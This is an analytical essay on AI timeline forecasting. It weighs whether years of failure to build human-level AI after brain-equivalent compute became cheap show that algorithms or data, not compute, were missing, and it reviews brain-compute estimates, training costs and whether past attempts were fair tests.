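# Does repeated failure to build AI on cheap hardware show that something other than compute is missing?

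## What the question is and where it came from

Since at least the 1980s, researchers have tried to predict from the falling price of computers when human-level AI will arrive. Human-level AI means programs that do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person, at no greater cost. The usual method is to estimate how much compute the brain uses (compute is the amount of calculation a computer does or can do) and then to work out when a machine of that power will be cheap. Grace (2015), in *How AI timelines are estimated*, collected the published analyses and found that about half of them rested on extrapolated hardware. By the lowest estimates of the brain's power, such machines have been affordable for well over a decade, and human-level AI did not arrive with them. What can anyone learn from that? The simplest answer is a short argument:

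1. If compute had been the only thing missing, somebody would have built human-level AI soon after enough compute became cheap.
2. Enough compute has been cheap for ten years.
3. Nobody has built human-level AI.

Therefore something other than compute was missing, such as better algorithms or the right data.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject a premise. The third premise can be assumed for now. The second depends on a compute threshold, the amount of compute that someone claims is enough for human-level AI. Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by many factors of ten. If the true requirement is a thousand times the claimed one, researchers lacked enough compute throughout ten years of failure, and those failures are almost no evidence about algorithms.

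The first premise can be false even if the threshold is right, because cheap machines still need people to program them. If only a few people tried, or if they used computers far smaller than the ones they could in principle have bought, they would have failed whether or not anything else was missing. The first premise therefore amounts to the claim that the ten years included a fair test, meaning a set of attempts that would probably have succeeded if compute had been the only thing missing.

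The word "soon" is also imprecise. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, set out the optimistic argument that computers more powerful than the brain will become cheap within several decades, and that people will probably write the software within two decades after that. The inference from failure reverses this argument. Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, a note on their talk, put the second step at thirty years. A decade of failure is well short of either delay. It is some evidence against the optimists, because part of the period in which they expected success has passed, but it does not refute them.

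### Units and kinds of compute

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is how many a machine does per second. Older writings measure speed in MIPS, millions of instructions per second. The two are not strictly comparable, but in real computers they roughly track each other. Grace (2015), in a later post on the price of brain-sized hardware, used a rule of thumb that a machine's speed in millions of FLOP/s is about 2.3 × MIPS^0.89. The roboticist Hans Moravec put the brain at 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second, which the rule converts to about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Grace assumed that prices fall tenfold every four years, so this threefold difference amounts to about two years of price decline, which is small compared with the disagreement over the brain's speed.

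A compute threshold can refer to running compute or training compute, and the difference matters. Running compute is the number of operations per second needed to operate a finished AI. Moravec's figure measures running compute, since it describes an adult brain at work. Training compute is the total number of operations, measured in FLOP, used to produce an AI by learning. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that studied the brain's computing power, used this distinction to object to forecasts like Moravec's: hardware that can run an AI is not enough, because somebody also has to train the AI, which requires running it a great deal.

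The 2019 essay *On AI and Compute* estimated that training AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned only to play the board game Go, took about 10^23 operations. A computer that matched Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed, 10^14 operations per second, would take about 32 years to do that many.

Research compute is the number of operations used in all the experiments, including failed ones, that lead to a working method. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three AI companies' total spending on research and development compute with the part spent on the final training runs of released models. The final runs accounted for 9.6% of the total at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, so total spending was about four to ten times the spending on final runs. The ratio may be smaller when measured in operations, because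 experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do. All three companies started from methods that were known to work, and a group that has to find the method first may need many more failed experiments.

So "enough compute became cheap in 2010" is three claims, and the one about running an AI can be true while the other two are false. An argument that sets its threshold by the compute needed to run an AI, but then counts failures to *develop* one, switches from one claim to another.

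### What it means for something to be missing

*On AI and Compute* also gives a simple equation relating hardware to software, in which capability equals compute times algorithms. The second factor is algorithmic efficiency, or how much a method achieves with a given amount of compute, and the product is often called effective compute. The essay was prompted by OpenAI's finding that the compute used in the largest AI projects had doubled every three and a half months since 2012, much faster than most people had realised. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, took this as bad news. He reasoned that the systems were no more capable than before the finding but had used far more compute than people thought, so their algorithms had to be worse than everyone had supposed. The essay's author had at first concluded instead that the systems must be more capable than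 they looked. Whether to revise the estimate of algorithms or of capability depends on how accurately one can observe capability, and the author conceded that Garfinkel's revision was probably the right default.

The inference from a decade of failure has the same form. Suppose that human-level AI needs capability H, and that researchers with compute C did not reach it. Then their algorithmic efficiency was below H/C. But the equation also implies that they could have closed the gap with either better algorithms or more compute. If hardware and software can substitute for each other like this, "something other than compute was missing" is true only relative to the threshold C. With a million times C, the same poor algorithms might have been enough.

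AI Impacts, a group that studies when advanced AI will arrive, contrasts this picture with another in *Research topic*, its list of open problems. In the second picture, human-level AI requires a certain amount of hardware and certain developments in software, and a surplus of one can't make up for a lack of the other. The group found substitution between hardware and software the more natural model, because people can do many tasks either with crude software on a lot of hardware or with good software on little. It also noted that almost nobody had studied the question.

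For these reasons it is better to ask about the binding obstacle than about what is missing. The binding obstacle is the missing ingredient that would bring success, or the most progress, if it alone were supplied. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes how two ingredients can limit each other: researchers who are short of compute cannot test their ideas, and spare compute is no use to a laboratory that has no ideas to test. In its model, software progress is proportional to (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. Doubling labour alone speeds up progress by 46%, slightly more than the 37% from doubling compute alone, so neither is *the* missing ingredient. The model also shows why "algorithms, not compute" can be a misleading verdict. If the algorithms were missing because nobody had enough compute to run the experiments that would have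 found them, compute was indirectly the obstacle.

### How the failure became evidence

The inference grew out of a section of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) titled "Why the past failure of AI is no argument against its future success". Bostrom was answering people who took the stagnation of AI in the 1970s and 1980s as a sign that the project was hopeless. He replied that researchers in those years had machines that did about 10^6 operations per second, whereas human-like performance seemed to need at least 10^14 and perhaps 10^17. Their machines were too slow by a factor of at least a hundred million. The researchers would have failed even with perfect algorithms, so their failure does not show whether the algorithms were any good.

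Bostrom added as positive evidence that the computers of the seventies had roughly the power of an insect's brain and reached roughly the intelligence of an insect. This is the weaker half of the case. In a comment that Issawiki's *Hardware argument for AI timelines* reproduces, Garfinkel recalled often meeting the same claim about AI systems built decades later, again with the remark that computers had just reached the level of an insect. If people call a machine "insect-level" whenever it is impressive but plainly limited, then the match between computing power and intelligence comes partly from how they use the label. The argument from the shortfall does not need the match, however.

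Inadequate hardware can explain the failure to build AI only until human-equivalent hardware arrives. Bostrom said in the paper that such hardware was on its way and that the cause of past failure would then be gone. If AI kept failing after that, there would have to be another reason.

In a note added to the paper in October 2005, Bostrom wrote that the fastest supercomputer, IBM's Blue Gene/L, had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second, passing the lower estimate for the brain. He added that there seemed to have been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI in recent years. In March 2008, he noted more interest in the subject but apparently still no major breakthrough.

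Those two and a half years are weak evidence, because by the original paper's own standards the test had barely begun in 2008. Bostrom had warned that the first machines of this size would be the world's best supercomputers, and that researchers in general AI might wait up to another decade for theirs. He had also never treated hardware as sufficient. He expected the software to come from neuroscience, and his "wild guess" was that the necessary knowledge might be available by 2012. The higher estimate of 10^17 was still a long way off.

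Others were readier to draw a conclusion. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, judged from the history of AI that the biggest bottleneck was "software, not hardware", and that nobody had yet come close to the right algorithms. In the same year, Sandberg pointed out that hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, with no equally radical improvement in machine intelligence. But most of that history falls in the period that Bostrom's argument rules out as evidence. A billionfold increase from 10^6 operations per second gives 10^15, and only the last factor of ten is above even the lower estimate for the brain. Sandberg also observed that in many domains better software often seemed to bring bigger jumps in performance than better hardware did. This evidence does not depend on any hardware threshold, but it concerns the sources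 of progress rather than the failure to build AI.

Grace stated the inference most clearly in April 2015, starting from two extremes. In the first, the brain uses easy algorithmic ideas, and the first people with enough hardware who try something brain-like will get something about as good as a brain. In the second, the brain depends on large algorithmic secrets, and it would take unimaginable warehouses of computers to make up for not knowing them. Most possibilities lie somewhere between. Grace wrote that if we were sure we had "uneventfully passed human-level hardware", we could exclude the first extreme, in which hardware is overwhelmingly important, and then begin to exclude similar views, such as the view that hardware is pretty important.

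This claim is more careful than the three-line argument. In it, the importance of hardware is a matter of degree, and the failure first rules out the possibilities in which hardware matters most. The claim also depends on being sure of the price of running a brain's worth of compute, which in 2015 nobody was. The estimates Grace had gathered ranged from $3 an hour to $1 trillion an hour. If the lowest was right and hardware mattered much more than software, the robot revolution should already have been under way.

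Two years later, AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) defined human-level hardware as hardware that performs as many computations per second as a brain, at a similar cost. It gave a 30% chance that such hardware already existed, a 45% chance that it would arrive by 2040 and a 25% chance that it would come later. Given these estimates, if hardware mattered a lot more than software, human-level AI should appear within several decades, or possibly should have appeared already. It had not, which AI Impacts called "some evidence against hardware progress being so important".

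"Some" is about right. Even someone certain that AI would arrive as soon as the hardware did would, on those odds, have put a 70% chance on there being no AI by 2017, so its absence then was only weak evidence against that view. That evidence gets stronger only as the years pass and it becomes more likely that we have crossed the threshold, and only if people were really trying to build AI.

To get from the bare fact of failure to a conclusion about its cause, one therefore has to work through the following steps, in this order:

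1. Fix the compute threshold, which means saying how much compute, of which kind, and when it became cheap enough for the people who might have used it.
2. Judge whether the attempts made after that date were a fair test.
3. List the rival obstacles, including the possibility that the threshold was too low, and work out what each would have led one to expect.
4. Calculate how far the failure should shift belief between them, first with a known threshold and then with one that could lie anywhere across many factors of ten.
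5. Try the method on past cases in which people eventually found out what the obstacle had been.
6. Apply it to AI from 2005 to 2026. The period opened with Bostrom seeing no breakthrough. By its end the chief scientist of OpenAI was proposing common limits to pace the growth of AI, and Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied on behalf of the rival company Anthropic.

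## Setting how much compute is enough and when it became cheap

How long people have failed to build AI on sufficient hardware depends on which kind of compute is measured, how much is enough and what price counts as cheap. Under defensible choices, the count could start anywhere from the 1970s to the end of this century.

### Estimates of running compute

The best-known low estimate comes from the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, chose it because robot-vision programs already did a similar job, which gave him a rate of exchange between nerve tissue and computer instructions. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, each signalling an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image, and Moravec took the retina to process about ten such images a second. A vision program needs about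 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. So matching the retina takes

100 instructions × 1,000,000 detections × 10 images per second = 10^9 instructions per second.

The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, which brings the total to 10^14.

The scaling step is the doubtful one. In the 1980s Moravec scaled up by the number of neurons and got 10^13. He later switched to volume, as he recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. He also checked his estimate against chess. Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, had the chess-playing power of a 3-million-MIPS computer, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain, and Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov's brain played chess at a thirtieth of its full efficiency. But there is no independent evidence for that fraction. A three-hundredth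 would have sounded just as plausible, so the agreement adds little support for his estimate.

Bostrom got his higher figure by counting signals in the brain, which has about 10^11 neurons with 5 × 10^3 synapses (connections) each. He assumed that every synapse carries 100 signals a second of 5 bits each, which gives 2.5 × 10^17, and he rounded this to 10^17 operations per second. He regarded this as close to an upper limit, since the brain seems to repeat much of its work. A programmer who replaced each group of a thousand neurons with one efficient routine would need a thousand times less compute, which accounts for the gap between his two figures. But Bostrom noted that unless people can write those routines without first building a whole brain, they will learn how to reduce the compute only after they have human-level AI. The first human-level AI could therefore need 10^17 operations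 per second, even if later copies needed only 10^14.

The most thorough estimate is in Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for Open Philanthropy that drew on conversations with more than 30 experts. Carlsmith found 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible, with a median of about 10^15 for the type of brain model he thought best supported. Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) gives the core calculation as about 10^15 synapses, each passing roughly one spike a second, at roughly one FLOP per spike. Bostrom's total is about 250 times higher, mainly because he assumed that each synapse carries a hundred signals a second. Carlsmith gave less weight to arguments from the retina, partly because it differs from the rest of the brain and partly because nobody is sure how many FLOP/s are needed to reproduce everything it does. Some recent neural-network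 models of retinal cells suggest higher numbers than Moravec's.

All three figures are for a program that does what the brain does, by any method. Copying a brain in detail takes much more compute. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) estimates the compute needed for three levels of detail that participants in the authors' workshop considered most plausible: 10^18 FLOP/s to simulate a network of spiking neurons, 10^22 to include the electrical behaviour within each cell, and 10^25 to include its chemistry. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* (2015) gives an overall range of 10^12 to 10^28 for published estimates.

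The low and high figures are estimates for different approaches, so the range is more useful than it looks. With 10^22 FLOP/s and a good enough scan, one might copy a brain without understanding how it thinks, whereas with 10^15 one needs to know which details to leave out. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough, and put the chance that the task needs more than 10^21 below 10%, but only "given the right software, which may be very hard to create".

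A computer can also pass a FLOP/s threshold and still be unable to run the program, because it has too little memory or moves data too slowly. Carlsmith's figures assume that the computer has all the memory it can use and moves data without delay, which is not true of real machines. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a brain simulation, he lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the strengths of all the synapses, so his program had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

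### What price counts as cheap

In 1998 the largest supercomputers were already within a factor of a hundred of Moravec's figure, and he expected their successors to pass it within a decade. He did not think this would bring human-level AI, since nobody would use a $20 million machine to develop one artificial person when "millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". He expected human-level machines to make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000, which he predicted would happen in the 2020s.

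Grace thought Moravec's price of $1,000 was far too low and used $1 million. That is roughly the value of a computer that lasts three years, runs most of the day and night, and replaces a worker who earns $50 an hour. Even at 40 hours a week, it would be worth about $300,000. A $1,000 computer working those hours would cost 16 cents an hour, hundreds of times less than the worker's wage. If prices fall tenfold every four years, enough compute becomes available at Grace's price twelve years earlier than at Moravec's.

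Grace has the stronger argument about what a buyer would pay for a working AI. But failed attempts happen before there is anything to sell, so the relevant budget is what someone will spend on a program that may not work. Moravec's own forecasts show how much this budget can vary. In 1974 he put the brain at 10^12 operations per second and imagined a project on the scale of Apollo that would reach that speed in about ten years for a few billion dollars, but no such project followed. By the mid-1980s he was waiting for a $10,000 computer that could perform 10^13 operations per second, which he expected by about 2020 or 2030, and in the 1990s for a $1,000 computer that could perform 10^14. Between 1974 and the 1990s, his estimate of the speed required rose a hundredfold, while the budget he assumed fell by a factor of more than a million.

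His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, thought existing computers were powerful enough and only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. In the early 1970s those computers did about 10^6 operations per second and cost about a million dollars. Anyone who accepts McCarthy's threshold has to explain why half a century of attempts to build AI failed.

Grace's range of $3 to $1 trillion an hour comes from multiplying different estimates of the brain's computing power by a single price. In 2015, one FLOP/s cost about $10^-13 an hour. Moravec's estimate, converted to 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, therefore comes to $3 an hour. The estimate favoured by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, 10^16 FLOP/s, comes to $1,000, and the estimates for three levels of brain emulation come to $100,000, $1 billion and $1 trillion. At the same price, Carlsmith's median estimate from five years later comes to $100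 an hour, the figure Grace used for a well-paid human.

If prices kept falling at the long-run rate of tenfold every four years, the emulations would match that wage in 2027, 2043 and 2055. But by 2017 AI Impacts had found that a tenfold fall was taking 10 to 16 years. At that pace, the cheapest emulation would not reach $100 an hour until between 2045 and 2063.

AI Impacts put all of this into one formula:

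T = log_R(H/C)

T is the number of years until hardware matches the brain at a human's price. H is the FLOP/s a dollar must buy for that to happen, C is the FLOP/s a dollar buys now, and R is the factor by which FLOP/s per dollar grows each year. After T years a dollar buys C × R^T, and the formula gives the T at which this equals H.

To estimate H, AI Impacts started from how fast the brain moves information and converted this to between 10^16 and 34 × 10^16 FLOP/s, using the ratio between the two measures in supercomputers. A machine that replaces a $100-an-hour human around the clock for three years is worth $2.6 million. Dividing the FLOP/s range by that value gives an H of 0.4 to 13 × 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar. In 2017, C was 0.3 to 30 × 10^9 FLOP/s per dollar, and R was between 1.16 and 1.78. The most favourable values of H and C gave T = –14, which means human-level hardware would have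 arrived around 2003. The least favourable gave T = 41, or about 2058.

Both ends of that range use the slow growth rate, 1.16, because slower growth puts both ends further from the present. With R at 1.78, the same H and C give a range from three and a half years in the past to ten and a half years in the future. So uncertainty about how fast prices fall widens the range from 14 years to 55.

AI Impacts also ran the calculation with probability distributions instead of end points. The chance that human-level hardware had already arrived was 20% to 40%, depending on how widely they let H vary, and their published 30% comes from this range. If we spread the 45% they gave to the years up to 2040 evenly over those years, the chance that such hardware exists, and so that the count of years has begun, reaches about 48% by the end of 2026.

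Prices since then point to an earlier start, at least for the lower estimates of the brain's compute. Carlsmith noted that in 2020 Nvidia's V100 chip did about 10^14 FLOP/s and cost about $10,000. By the mid-2020s its successor, the H100, which does about 10^15 FLOP/s, rented for roughly $2 an hour. If Carlsmith's median is right, an hour of brain-equivalent compute now costs less than the hourly minimum wage in most rich countries.

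### The compute needed for learning

Training an AI can take vastly more compute than running it. Carlsmith's example is ResNet-152, a 2015 program that recognises objects in pictures. It uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify one image, but training it took about 10^19, a billion times as many. Moravec foresaw part of this. He expected big computers at the factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the one in the robot, to do the learning once, and the makers to then copy the results into every robot. By his figures, that factory computer would do 10^17 operations per second.

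Nobody has directly measured how much training compute human-level AI would take, so forecasters again turned to biology. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) used three biology-based amounts of compute to estimate the chance of success as compute grows.

The smallest amount of compute is what a brain would use in two weeks. Davidson reasoned that developers would have to run the first human-level AI for at least that long to find its faults. Two weeks is about 10^6 seconds, so at Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain, the total is 10^21 FLOP. Davidson gave no chance of success with less.

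Next comes lifetime compute, the operations that a human brain performs while growing up. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP.

This figure inherits every doubt about running compute. With Moravec's 10^14 it falls to 10^23, and with Bostrom's 10^17 it rises to 10^26.

The largest estimate covers the whole of evolution. In a 2020 draft report, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, multiplied the time since the first neurons (10^16 seconds) by the number of animals alive at any moment (10^20) and the compute of an average animal (10^5 FLOP/s). The result is 10^41 FLOP. The average animal here is roughly a nematode worm, because small animals far outnumber large ones.

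Cotra gave the lifetime and evolution figures little weight and relied mostly on an estimate for a hypothetical neural network that runs on about ten times as much compute as a brain. She extrapolated from the observed behaviour of smaller networks to estimate how much training it would need. Alexander summarises the result as about 10^30 FLOP multiplied by the "horizon", the number of seconds the system must act before it can tell whether it did well. The research group Epoch AI gives her central value as 3 × 10^34 FLOP for horizons between about twenty minutes and eleven days.

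For each amount of compute, the third column of the table shows when the first computer of that speed, or the first training run of that size, appeared or would appear. The last column shows when $1 million bought or will buy that much.

| Threshold | Amount | First built or run | Affordable for $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Running compute** | **FLOP/s** | | |
| Computers of the early 1970s (McCarthy's view) | 10^6 | by the 1970s | 1970s |
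| Retina comparison | 10^14 | 2005 | about 2012 |
| Carlsmith's median | 10^15 | 2008 | about 2016 |
| Synapse count at 100 signals a second | 10^17 | by 2020 | 2024–2030 |
| Emulation of spiking neurons | 10^18 | 2021 | 2028–2040 |
| Emulation of electrical detail | 10^22 | not yet | 2044–2080 |
| Emulation of cell chemistry | 10^25 | not yet | 2056–2110 |
| **Training compute** | **FLOP in total** | | |
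| Two weeks of brain operation | 10^21 | about 2016 | about 2010 |
| Lifetime compute | 10^24 | by 2022 | 2024–2030 |
| Cotra's neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | about 2040 | after 2060 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | after 2050 | 2090s at the earliest |

The dates for the fastest computers come from IBM's Blue Gene/L (2005) and Roadrunner (2008), Japan's Fugaku (2020), which does about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, and a pod of Google's TPU v4 chips (2021). The past prices are based on three points. The first is a cluster of 1,100 Macintosh computers that Virginia Tech built in 2004 for about $6 million, which did 10^13 operations per second. The other two are Grace's price for 2015 and the V100 in 2020. For training, Cotra estimated that a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP in 2020. Later prices are assumed to fall tenfold every four to ten years.

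Training runs passed the two-week mark between ResNet-152 and AlphaGo Zero, which used 10^23 FLOP in 2017. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 used 3 × 10^23 in 2020 and cost about $4.6 million to train. Google's PaLM used 2.5 × 10^24 in 2022, which is more than lifetime compute. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) reports data from Epoch AI in which the compute available for such runs grew 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, the largest runs of 2026 would use about 4 × 10^26. The later rows of the table assume that this trend continues. No budget can grow that fast for decades, so the dates in those rows are the earliest possible.

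The date when enough compute became cheap depends heavily on whether one counts running or training compute. Someone who counts running compute, uses the retina figure and allows $1 million can say that enough has been cheap since about 2012. Someone who thinks an AI must first do a human lifetime's worth of learning has to put the date at 2022 or later, so there has not yet been a decade of failure. For the two-week row, a million dollars would have bought the required 10^21 FLOP around 2010, but nobody used that much on a single system until about six years later.

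### Whether the brain is a useful yardstick

Nearly every row of the table compares a program with a brain or with the process that produced brains. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of advanced AI since the 1990s, rejects such comparisons altogether in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). The human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because we know that chips and neurons use energy in quite different ways. Yudkowsky argues that they use computation just as differently, and that we find the comparison tempting only because we know so little about how brains compute or how the first human-level AI will.

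Yudkowsky argues that AI's arrival date depends on the compute available, how much people know about building minds, and the compute needed at each level of knowledge. Moravec could graph only the available compute. The compute needed falls as knowledge grows, so there is no fixed threshold for the graph to cross. Yudkowsky is also confident that a good design could use fewer operations than the brain. Even a fast-firing neuron typically produces only about 200 spikes a second, so the brain has to use many parallel operations for some work that a chip could do with fewer operations, one after another.

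Yudkowsky's use of Moravec as a cautionary tale is less convincing. In the dialogue, Moravec predicts human-level AI for about 2010, when he expects supercomputers to reach 10^13 operations per second, and Yudkowsky says they reached it in 2008. But by Moravec's account, several supercomputers had passed 10^13 by the early 2000s, and his book had forecast a $10,000 computer of that power by 2020 or 2030. Whether his forecast had failed by 2010 therefore depends on whether it meant computing power at the price of a supercomputer or at $10,000.

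Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the criticism targeted assumptions Cotra had not made. Addressing the 20 watts in a passage that Alexander quotes, he wrote that he would be interested in a forecast based on power if AI performance rose systematically with the power a system used for computing, if that power were just coming within reach of the brain's, and if there were no better measure. Compute is the better measure, since the main use of extra power is to do more computing. This seems right, but it shows only that compute is sensible to track, not that a program needs as much of it as a brain does.

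Karnofsky concedes that point in his other defence, *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He argues that the brain is proof that some method achieves general intelligence with the compute a brain has. The best method therefore needs at most that much, and human-level AI may come well before anyone has that much compute.

An upper limit on the compute AI needs doesn't tell a forecaster when AI will arrive, but it is nearly all that the argument from failure requires. To claim that compute was not what was missing, one needs an amount that was enough. If a smaller amount would also have been enough, researchers had sufficient compute even earlier, and their failure has lasted longer. So Yudkowsky's belief that good programs need less compute than brains weakens Moravec's forecast but strengthens the argument from failure.

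The rest of his objection still applies, because the methods people know may need more compute than the ceiling for the best possible method. Lifetime compute is the clearest example. Evolution had already shaped the child's brain before it began learning, so 10^24 FLOP is enough only for a learner with a similar start. The evolution figure is much larger because it includes the search for that starting point. Even 10^41 FLOP is not a secure ceiling, since it covers only activity in nervous systems, and a programmer would also have to simulate the world in which the animals lived and competed.

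Cotra tried to allow for the gap between known methods and nature's by assuming that machines of her day were a few hundred times less efficient than the brain. According to Epoch AI, this and other adjustments raised her median for the lifetime comparison from 10^24 to about 10^28 FLOP. At the growth rate above, the largest runs would not reach that until about 2028. But David Schneider-Joseph, in a comment that Alexander passed on in *Open Thread 422*, pointed out that this efficiency penalty rested on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these had nothing to do with the state of AI in 2020 and would have given much the same penalty twenty years earlier or later. This is a serious defect for anyone counting failures, because the penalty is supposed to measure how good the algorithms were at the time.

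The best evidence on how fast the compute requirement falls is a comparison of Cotra's forecast with what happened. Alexander reports that she expected algorithmic efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, based largely on one study of image recognition, but at the frontier of AI it tripled each year. Compute also grew 3.6-fold, so effective compute rose almost elevenfold a year, compared with the less than fourfold Cotra had expected. When John Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's later version of her model, the date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030. Alexander counts the outcome partly in Cotra's favour, because progress stayed smooth enough to measure as effective compute, without the sudden change of method that Yudkowsky had thought likely.

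If efficiency triples every year, the amount of compute needed to build a given AI depends on the date. Over six years, efficiency improves by a factor of about 700. Suppose that someone in 2026 built a human-level AI with 10^24 FLOP of training. That would not show that 10^24 FLOP had been enough in 2020, when the same result would have taken about 7 × 10^26 FLOP with the methods then known, more than two thousand times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

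## Judging whether the failed attempts were a fair test

A fast computer can exist without anyone using it to try to build AI. According to Moravec, roboticists could not get time on the supercomputers that had passed 10^13 operations per second by the early 2000s. In 2004, self-steering vehicles from the company Seegrid ran on about 10^9 operations per second, ten thousand times less. The vehicles' limitations were not evidence of what anyone could have done with a supercomputer.

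So once the threshold and the date are fixed, the next thing to find out is what researchers did with the compute. The years after the date were a fair test if they met six conditions:

1. **Researchers had the machines.** To check this, find out what people working on AI ran their programs on, and for how many hours, instead of looking up the fastest computer of the year.
2. **The machines suited the work.** Compare the speed that researchers measured on their own programs with the manufacturer's peak figure.
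3. **Someone tried methods able to use the compute.** See whether the results kept improving as people gave the method more of it.
4. **There was compute for many experiments.** Divide all the compute a group had by the amount that one full-size attempt took.
5. **Enough years passed for trial and error.** Compare the period with the time that similar discoveries took once their tools were available.
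6. **The needed data were at hand.** Find out whether the data existed in a form that computers could read, and whether researchers could get them.

One unmet condition can be enough to make an attempt fail. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) applies the "Anna Karenina principle" to computing. Under this principle, success requires many things to go right, and a single deficiency causes failure.

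If the last condition was not met because the data did not exist, then something other than compute was missing, and the three-line argument's conclusion is true. Missing data count only against the narrower conclusion that the *algorithms* were at fault. Similarly, not meeting the third condition makes the test unfair only if a good method was known and nobody ran it on a big enough machine. If nobody had invented a good method, that is the kind of missing ingredient that repeated failure should reveal.

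### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

The best-known claim that AI never had a fair test is Moravec's. He held that computers in general became a hundred thousand times faster between 1960 and 1990, while the computers that ran AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS because the budget for each machine fell about as fast as computers improved. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, puts the price of these machines at $10 million in the mid-1960s, $1 million in the 1970s, $100,000 in the early 1980s and $10,000 in the late 1980s. For most of the 1970s AI researchers used the PDP-10, which ran at just under 1 MIPS, and then they bought Vax minicomputers and later Sun workstations, which were far cheaper and about as fast. Military funding had shrunk after the Vietnam War, and when money returned in the 1980s, more groups shared it.

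By 1990 a $1,000 personal computer ran at 1 MIPS, and there was no reason to buy anything slower. After that the power available to a typical AI program doubled every year, reaching 30 MIPS in 1994 and 500 in 1998. Moravec credited this increase with making possible programs that read text, recognised speech and drove across country. He also cited EQP, a program that in 1996 ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer and proved an algebra conjecture that had defeated mathematicians for sixty years. At 1 MIPS the same run would have taken about five years, and few researchers would have waited that long to learn whether an idea worked.

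Whether the failures during the freeze were a fair test depends on how much compute AI needs. By Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, 1 MIPS was so far below what was needed that the attempts of those thirty years tested nothing. By McCarthy's threshold, nearly every AI laboratory had enough compute for decades, so the first condition was met about as well as it could be.

Few people may have been trying to build human-level AI. Open Philanthropy (2016) reviewed the history of AI forecasts and found that few experts seemed to discuss human-level AI as a medium-term possibility after about 1973, partly because the earlier optimism had failed so badly. Someone who spent the 1980s improving a program for diagnosing infections was doing AI research, but it is a stretch to count that work as a failed attempt at human-level AI.

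### The typical machine or the best one

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (March 1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked whether AI progress follows the computer of the median researcher or the fastest computer that any AI researcher has. If it follows the median, funders could speed up AI by firing most of the researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest. If it follows the fastest, Moravec had to show how fast that computer was between 1960 and 1990. Hanson thought that AI researchers had been using Connection Machines, which had thousands of small processors, before 1990. He added that many researchers had avoided the fields Moravec cited because they believed their own were limited by knowledge rather than computing power.

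Moravec replied that AI had never had enough money for a supercomputer. Most supercomputers were at laboratories that designed nuclear weapons or at the National Security Agency, which used them to break codes, and even the weather service had to make do with less. Chess programs were an exception within AI, because computer companies lent fast machines to run them. A minor reason, he said, was that McCarthy and others had taught generations of students that they didn't need more computing power.

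This is probably right about typical researchers but wrong about the best-equipped ones, some of whom worked at Moravec's own university, Carnegie Mellon. *Neural Network Simulation at Warp Speed* (Pomerleau, Gusciora and colleagues, 1988) describes training neural networks on the Warp, a ten-processor machine that cost about $350,000 and had a peak speed of 10^8 FLOP/s. On NETtalk, a small network that learns to read English aloud, the Warp was 340 times faster than a machine comparable to a Vax. The group also routinely used the Warp to train a network that steered a van along roads. Showing that network 50,000 simulated images forty times each took three and a half hours, compared with seven weeks at the Vax's speed.

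A year later, Witbrock and Zagha (1989), also at Carnegie Mellon, achieved a further fiftyfold speedup. *An Implementation of Back-Propagation Learning on GF11, a Large SIMD Parallel Computer* describes how they trained NETtalk on an experimental IBM machine about 500 times faster than on the group's usual computer. One of them had been training networks to recognise spoken digits, and a typical run took a week, which allows only about fifty experiments a year. If those networks had sped up as much, a run would have taken twenty minutes. For the fourth condition, this reduction in run time matters more than the machine's peak speed.

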